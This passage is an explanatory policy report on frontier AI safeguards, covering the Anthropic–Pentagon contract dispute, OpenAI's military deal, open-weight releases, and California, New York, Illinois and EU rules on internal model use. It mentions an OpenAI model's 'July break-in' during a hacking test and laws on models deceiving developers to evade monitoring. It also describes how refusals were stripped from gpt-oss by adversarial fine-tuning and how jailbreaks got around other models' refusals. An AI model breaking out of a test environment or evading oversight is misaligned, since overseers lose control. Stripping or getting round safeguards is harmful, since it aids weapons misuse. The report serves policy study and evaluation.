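The contract language could still affect safeguards against catastrophes. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons may also block some lawful work, such as studying a pathogen to develop a vaccine. A customer with a right to every lawful use could argue that the classifier breaches the contract.

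### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions before deploying Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that Claude wasn't reliable enough to use lethal force autonomously. He also argued that existing law doesn't deal with the kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible.

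On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

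Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

In a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic replied that it had no way to reach a deployed model, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. This lack of access, which cleared Anthropic of the suspicion, also meant that it could do little to enforce its own safeguards.

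Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The judge noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

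On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

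On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

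A win may come too late to restore Anthropic's place at the Pentagon. Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would move by the end of the month. The government as a whole has been less consistent. In April, while the dispute was in court, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model.

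### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said the Pentagon may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions, or directing autonomous weapons. These limits are close to Anthropic's, but OpenAI said it could also enforce them technically. Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'*, a summary of the company's announcement, reports that OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safeguards, runs the models in a secure cloud, and involves staff with security clearances.

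If that is accurate, OpenAI has more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. It could run a biological classifier in the cloud and have cleared staff investigate the alerts. But having the right to do this doesn't show that OpenAI does it. The government completely redacted the "System Oversight" section of the contract papers that The Intercept obtained. The papers also provide for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military units, but their job is to help people use the system, not to check for misuse.

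The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such oversight section. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance within days, after public criticism. The new text, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban includes tracking people with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

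Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he didn't believe the contract excluded those agencies, because excluding them would hinder intelligence analysis for the war against Iran. Another former official thought the word "intentionally" left a loophole. An analyst who collected Americans' messages while looking for foreign ones could say the surveillance was unintentional.

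Refusals caused a separate argument in September. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract didn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A Pentagon spokesman eventually said that the phrase appeared in no active contract with OpenAI.

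The document is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI supplied. The equivalent section of the later contract for classified networks is redacted, so the public can't compare the two. A low refusal rate could be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the requests are about. A model that helps to plan an air strike but refuses to help with a nerve agent would be consistent with OpenAI's framework.

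### Who should set the limits?

The government mainly argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael claimed in court papers that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it "in real time" for permission to make an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But the worry is reasonable, because people planning a missile defence would not want to wait for a software company's permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the judge gave this kind of operational uncertainty too little weight.

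This is a good argument against case-by-case approval, but it is weaker against limits that both sides agree on in advance. The Pentagon can read such limits before it signs and buy from another supplier if it dislikes them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Depending on a single supplier made switching harder, and Michael himself called the reliance on one model a mistake.

Anthropic's two limits also rest on different kinds of argument. Whether Claude can reliably choose a target is a technical question, and Anthropic knows a lot about how Claude fails because it trained the model. It has no special authority on the political question of whether the law allows too much surveillance, but it may still decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong, as other companies do.

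OpenAI's approach avoids much of this conflict by tying its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. But the government can change that policy by itself and has a large say in how to interpret the law. The Intercept concludes that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. OpenAI disagrees and says its limits are in the signed contract, which it has not published in full.

Critics of both companies object that outsiders have to take all of this on trust. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. She also objects to private companies deciding what guardrails apply in war, which she considers a duty of the state. Both concerns are reasons to let someone independent of the company and the military inspect the system.

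A company can't enforce its usage limits if it can't find out whether a customer has broken them. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

### What would show that the safeguards are running?

Companies could disclose most of the useful evidence without revealing anything about military operations. For each model it supplies to a government, a company could state whether a biological classifier blocks answers, only records them, or doesn't run at all. Anthropic could include this in its next Risk Report and name the exemption it is relying on. It has already let a court publish a similar description of Claude Gov's monitoring.

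Test results would be more convincing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real work, which can show whether the model performs that work well. To find out whether it would help a rogue employee make a weapon, testers with security clearances would have to try to get that help from the version the agency uses, with its altered refusals and monitoring. The testers could publish whether the safeguards held without publishing the prompts.

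Somebody also has to read the alerts. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so an agency's inspector general could check how many prompts received a high score, who reviewed them and how quickly. For catastrophic misuse, these figures would matter more than the usage policy, because if the system can't block an answer, a quick review is the only remaining chance to stop the person who received it.

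## What is left of the safeguards when a model's weights are released?

A released model keeps its trained refusals and any gaps in its knowledge that the company created by filtering the training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the two open-weight models that August, acknowledges that OpenAI could not add safeguards or withdraw access after release.

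| Safeguard | What happens to it after release |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The gaps remain, but a user can fill them with further training or a web search |
| Trained refusals | They remain until someone trains them away |
| Classifiers | They stay on the company's servers, though another host can install its own |
| Monitoring and account bans | They work only where someone runs the model as a service |
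| Fixes and recall | The company can publish a safer version, but the old copies still work |
| Security against theft | It no longer has a purpose for this model |

A cloud company that hosts the model can add classifiers and ban users, so its customers may still face several safeguards. But someone who wants to misuse the model can run a private copy instead. The larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

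### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

Counting how often a model refuses harmful requests shows how it behaves before anyone has altered it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier open-weight releases, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for relying on such tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, they simulated an attack by training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

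Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusal rate to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser and was trained on expert data, including laboratory protocols into which another model had deliberately inserted errors. The hacking version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a vulnerable program to find hidden text.

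OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had placed below its High threshold, and with human experts' scores where it had them. For biology, it also compared them with the results of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline of about 20%; the released version scored 0 because it refused |
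| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | One point above o3, but below the expert consensus of 80% |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Below o3 and the expert baseline of 54% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below o3 and the expert baseline of 36.4% |
| Professional hacking challenges | Three points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

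SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and the browser rarely helped with them. The model mostly failed those tests for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues also tried letting it choose the best of several next steps, but none of their extra methods added more than four percentage points.

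OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level for biology or cybersecurity even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, since at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most tests. OpenAI had not given the other models the same training, so it probably underestimated their worst-case abilities, which makes the second conclusion more cautious.

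The results for data filtering were less encouraging. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. It did not halve them for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the datasets seemed to have made little difference.

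Removing a subject from the training data altogether may work better than halving how much of it the model sees. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues), also from August 2025, reports that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. But even a well-filtered model can look things up if the user gives it a browser, and browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology test.

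Removing a model's refusals is easier than restoring knowledge it lacks. The 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed only ten examples, and people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Wallace and colleagues treat ways to prevent users from retraining a model for certain tasks as something developers still need to work out.

### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on finding errors in protocols and created a new test from protocols not available online.

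METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements in testing that it could make within 14 working days, and METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for the High level.

OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning ones fixed before it saw the results. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so a reader can't tell how much more gpt-oss would have had to improve to reach them. This matters because METR considered o3 close to the High level, and o3 had already beaten the experts in three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Gpt-oss being less capable than o3 is therefore only modestly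 reassuring.

One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measures something the other tests miss. Keeping it seems right, but the judgement on gpt-oss may therefore have depended heavily on a test of 108 questions.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between a draft of the paper and the published version. The reference appeared in METR's discussion of OpenAI's response on the criteria for the High level, the subject on which METR most wanted more openness. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions.

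Another limitation is that OpenAI tested only for an attacker working alone. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from the improved version without paying for the retraining. OpenAI's definition of the threat excluded this scenario, although building on other people's versions is one of the main attractions of open models.

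The test provides good support for OpenAI's conclusion about hacking, since the model could not complete any of the simulated attacks without help. The conclusion about biology is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data and used simple tools, and that putting the filtered documents back might have made the model more capable. But a real attempt to make the model dangerous is far more informative than a refusal rate.

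### What has changed since gpt-oss?

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content according to a policy the user supplies. A business that runs its own copy of gpt-oss can use one to check prompts and answers, partly replacing the classifiers it would get through OpenAI's API. For its own services, OpenAI uses a similar model called Safety Reasoner, and smaller, faster classifiers select the content it examines. These tools help responsible businesses but don't stop attackers, who won't install them.

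OpenAI's models have also become much more capable. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below the High level for cybersecurity, but they expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Astra reached Critical a year later. The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI could safely release the weights of a current model.

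OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for fine-tuning tests before an open-weight release, but it sets no rule for a model that reaches the High capability threshold in those tests. OpenAI would need sufficient safeguards before deploying such a model, but it is hard to see what safeguards a downloaded model could have other than training that an attacker could not undo.

### Google's exception for open releases

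Google DeepMind explicitly allows weaker security than its recommended levels if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google needs some exception to publish the weights of a model covered by those levels, because it can't keep the weights secret and let everyone download them. But it doesn't explain which benefits count, how it would compare them with the risks, or who would decide.

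The exception applies at every threshold, including the one for a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Google warns that unrestricted access to such a model could be catastrophic without an effective defence. Google seems very unlikely to release the weights of such a model, but the framework does not rule it out.

Google would also have to meet its condition on deployment safeguards, because an open release is an external deployment. Its examples of these safeguards include safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. Of these, only the safety training would go with the weights, and Google acknowledges that releasing the weights may let people remove that training.

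Google would probably have to rely on its comparison with other companies' public models to accept the remaining risk from misuse. That comparison would then address the deployment condition, and the open-release exception would address the security condition.

Google's framework does not mention Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models. Google promises a critical capability assessment only for frontier models, and its definition of a frontier model excludes any Gemma model that is well behind the best Gemini model. Google says only that it "may" check non-frontier models to see whether they need the full assessment.

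Google therefore doesn't promise to assess Gemma in the same way as Gemini, though it may do so in practice. The definition of a frontier model suits open models badly because, as Gemini improves, Google can publish increasingly capable Gemma models that still don't count as frontier models. A weaker model that anyone can retrain may also be easier to misuse than a stronger one protected by classifiers.

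### Meta's rules for open releases

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is much more specific about where a model will run. It distinguishes internal use, access for vetted outsiders, trials with a small percentage of product users, closed release in Meta's products, and open release of the weights. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

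A new or substantially modified general-purpose model counts as frontier AI if Meta used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. It also counts if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models elsewhere. Finally, it counts if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards. This last rule avoids the problem with Gemma, because a dangerous model remains in scope after Meta has built a better one.

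Meta tests a model against the attackers it would face in the planned form of release. For a closed model, it considers people who can send prompts and try jailbreaks. For an open model, it also considers people who can train it further. Meta promises to train such a model in the dangerous domain to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. OpenAI did essentially the same with gpt-oss, but Meta has made it a standing commitment.

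The same model can therefore get different ratings depending on how it is released. In the main cyber tests, for example, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Suppose a model reaches 70% with the tools available in a chat app, but 80% after fine-tuning. Meta could rate it moderate for the app, but would have to rate it high for open release until Meta had completed harder tests.

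Meta can deploy a high-risk model only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Read strictly, this comes close to prohibiting the open release of such a model, since the safeguards would have to withstand retraining, but Meta doesn't say so. In its example of an acceptable result on a bioweapons test, the model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% under attack. Meta may raise these figures when the type of deployment increases the risk. For an open model, even 100% would be weak evidence of safety unless Meta measured it after someone had tried to train the refusals away.

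Meta also requires stricter access controls for the weights of high-risk models, to prevent theft. It doesn't explain how it could meet this requirement for a model it intends to publish. If Meta first offers a model in its products and later releases the weights, it has to update its public safety report promptly, which should let readers see whether the fine-tuning tests changed the result.

The change log shows how the main measures differ from those in Meta's first framework, published on 3 February 2025:

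| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta also changed the main standard for reaching the upper two levels. In 2025, the standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it is mostly whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one. The new standard is easier to meet, so more models should reach those levels. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers and committed to publishing safety reports.

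Meta's second framework covers more models and risks, but reaching a threshold has milder consequences. For open releases, "do not release" was a better starting point, because Meta can strengthen a closed model's safeguards if they prove inadequate but cannot do so once it has published the weights.

### The leading open-weight developers in China

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that China had embraced open-weight models, which researchers say is helping it close the gap with the United States. The decisions of a few Chinese companies therefore matter for everyone else's safety.

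Of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, only Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to withhold a model in the extreme case. Zhipu had not published a framework with thresholds, so nobody outside the company could tell when that promise would apply to an open release.

The companies' models have some safeguards. When OpenAI gave DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 its long questions about biological threats, it had to use jailbreaks to get around their refusals. But others have published a version of a smaller DeepSeek model with the refusals removed. The refusals show how the developers wanted the models to behave, but not whether the developers had tested what an attacker could turn the models into, nor what test result would have made them withhold the weights.

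Open release lets outsiders do some of this testing without special access from the developers. OpenAI could run its private biology tests on all three models, and SecureBio tested DeepSeek's. Outsiders can rarely examine a closed model so thoroughly. But such testing can begin only after the release, too late for a bad result to prevent it.

### Does it matter if similar models are already available?

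The main argument for releasing a capable model is that the marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what already exists, is small. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm. Withholding it would also deny people benefits. Researchers can inspect an open model, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. OpenAI expects open models to be particularly useful for health care in places where cost and privacy limit the alternatives.

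This argument is sound for a single release if the models are similar, but that is hard to establish. Some of OpenAI's test results were uncertain by several percentage points, and most of the tests measured harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack. Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily people can run or retrain them. Far more people can run a model that needs one processor than an equally capable model that needs a cluster.

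The larger problem is that each release can raise the baseline for the next one. Suppose companies consider a release safe if the model scores no more than three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biology. After ten such releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher, even though every company followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases does not end in High or Critical models that anyone can download.

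The baseline for comparison can move quickly, as it did while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 then came out before testing had finished. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Releases by two Chinese companies had therefore made an American model look safer to release. Other developers could now justify their own releases by comparing them with gpt-oss.

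Google's and Meta's frameworks only partly prevent a dangerous model from being judged acceptable because similar models already exist. Google defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach one even if other models are just as dangerous. But Google can compare the model with others when deciding whether to accept the risk. Meta likewise considers whether a catastrophe would be possible without general-purpose AI. Yet in its uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, the control group may use existing AI models. As those improve, a new model will appear to add less.

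A company could also set a fixed limit, so that competitors' releases could not justify increasingly dangerous releases of its own. It would retrain the model as an attacker might, and withhold the weights if the result reached its High threshold, whatever its competitors had already published. OpenAI effectively applied both this test and a comparison with competitors' models to gpt-oss, but has not promised to do so again. A company with a fixed limit would lose some users, and it would not stop a less careful developer. But it would not make the most dangerous models easier to get, or give others a reason to release more dangerous ones.

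Delaying the release of the weights could also reduce some of the risk. If a company first offers a model through its API for a year, it can learn how people try to misuse it, and defenders can use it to fix software flaws. This would help more with cyberattacks than with biological weapons, because a year is enough time to patch a great deal of software but probably not to develop and distribute vaccines against pathogens that nobody has made yet. Google makes a similar distinction in its security recommendations. It expects automated defences to limit the damage from a stolen cyber model but warns that defences against some biological and chemical threats are difficult to build.

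## What do the laws require where voluntary promises stop?

California requires large AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, so they can now be fined for breaking their own promises. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws go further than most companies' promises on internal use. But the state laws mostly list the subjects a framework must address and let each company decide what to promise, and none of them stops a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

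### Who has to comply?

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each release, such as the model's intended uses, but doesn't need a framework.

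New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) has the same two thresholds, as does Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July and became the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

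The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Models in this category get the strictest treatment. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
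| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Company revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Main trigger for public reports or model reports | Making the model available to a third party | The same | The same | Placing the model on the EU market |
| Who receives summaries about internal use | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Nobody, though the EU's AI Office receives the framework and incident reports |

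The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

### Which releases count?

Under all three state laws, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. That covers a chat app, an API and a download of the weights. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count, and Illinois adds research to that exception.

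A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A release to fifty vetted security firms triggers this duty, as a public launch does, because the firms are given the model to use.

This is stricter than Google's framework, which lets the company skip its capability assessment for a small private release. But the transparency report only has to summarise assessments that a company's framework required. If Google validly used its exception, it would still have to publish a report, but the report would contain little about risk.

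A "substantially modified" version of an existing model also needs a report, and each company explains in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing the model's system card. If the model counted as new or substantially modified, California required a transparency report by the release date, though not necessarily in the form of a system card.

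| Where the model runs | The three state laws | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | Mostly exempt before release, but a covered model's duties last for its whole life |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it, and regulators get confidential summaries | Disputed if the model never reaches the market |
| Consumer app, API and business service | Transparency report | Detailed model report to the AI Office |
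| Government system | The same as for a business, with exceptions for federal activity | No duties for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Released weights | Transparency report | Less paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk |

The federal exceptions could exclude much of what the military does with a model. None of the three states counts a risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" as catastrophic. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract forbade Anthropic to disclose anything about Claude Gov, for example, the contract would override any conflicting duty to report.

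### What California requires for internal use

A large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". It must also explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk.

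The company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. In New York, the company needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

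- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers an employee who uses an internal model to make a nerve agent, a danger that the companies' own rules on internal use largely leave out. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. That may be too narrow, because SB 53 introduces this risk with the word "including", which makes it one example of what a company must address.

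The public sees almost none of this, because the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law doesn't require the report to include anything from the summaries.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publicly disclose assessments of internal models. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, later changes removed that requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help a thief or a competitor, but it is harder to justify for basic facts, such as whether a company sent its summary on time.

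Serious incidents have a separate reporting deadline of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Most incidents count only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophe happens. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This exception excludes evaluations designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's July break-in would probably have to qualify under this exception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion for evaluations may not have applied.

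### Does the EU Act reach a model that never goes on sale?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company trains a model and gives it only to engineers in its Dublin office.

*The narrow reading* starts with Article 2 of the Act, which distinguishes a model from an AI system, the working product built around it. The Act applies to companies that place a system on the market or put it into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that, on this reading, using a system internally could trigger the Act, but using a model internally would not. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this by stating that the duties should apply "once" a model is on the market and by leaving out models used before then solely for research,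 development and prototyping.

*The broad reading* relies on another part of the same recital. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Engineers usually work with a model through a tool that connects it to the company's code and servers rather than with bare weights, so this reading would cover most models in everyday internal use.

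Kwon and Casper also think the exemption for scientific research is narrow. It would cover a deliberately misaligned model that exists only for safety experiments, but not a model that helps develop the next commercial product.

The recital also helps the companies by excluding models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion would cover a model that schedules meeting rooms, but probably not one that writes the training code for the company's next chatbot, which makes the broad reading more convincing for the uses that matter most. But recitals only guide interpretation, and the wording of Article 2 still favours the companies.

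The European Commission's guidelines, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), narrow the dispute by treating everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the company has released one version, a stronger internal version from the same run is therefore part of a model already on the market. The remaining dispute mainly concerns models from a new run that the company never releases.

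Even under the broad reading, European regulators might learn little about a purely internal model. The Code of Practice requires detailed model reports when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general framework and reports of serious incidents.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper found the same three problems in the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill.

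First, the laws' scope is unclear because neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. The threshold could depend on how long staff use a model, how many use it, or how much the company relies on its output. A company could call a model experimental for months while its engineers used it every day.

Second, companies can change internal models continuously, whereas customers need fixed versions. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February and connects it to more of its systems. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to update anything until the next quarterly summary. The EU Code requires an update after a material change, but again the company decides what is material.

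The third is that regulators can't see the internal models they are regulating. These models don't attract the complaints, research and press coverage that public ones do. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data, and at the time of the study, none of the laws provided an independent way to verify those summaries. New York will require large developers to register, which will identify the developers but not the models they run internally.

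Employees may be the only people who notice a false summary. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or a violation. The late amendments removed this protection for contractors, although contractors can have access to models with unusually few restrictions, as they did when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were missing.

Illinois passed its law after the study, and the law addresses part of the third gap. Every year from 2028, a large developer will have to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company. The auditor can see unredacted documents, has to assess the company's internal controls, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, including those on internal use. The company then publishes the report with redactions. The audit should expose a company that ignores its framework,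 but the auditor doesn't have to test the models or decide whether the framework is strict enough.

Kwon and Casper suggest addressing the scope problem by basing duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators could also limit the total computing power a company spends running a model internally. This would be easier to verify but would measure risk poorly. A model might rewrite the company's security software in an afternoon without exceeding the limit, yet exceed it by translating every company email.

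### What would a good report on internal use contain?

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single report format that would satisfy California law, New York law and the EU Code. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published the guide, mainly for the staff who test models and write these reports. Whenever a company began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would produce a report in which it had to argue that this use was safe. The report could usually focus on the company's most capable or riskiest internal model.

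The report would contain indicators for each combination of three risk factors and two sources of danger, one of which is insiders. The indicators about insiders would go mainly to regulators in confidence, which makes sense because a public description of how a company watches its staff could help a dishonest employee avoid detection.

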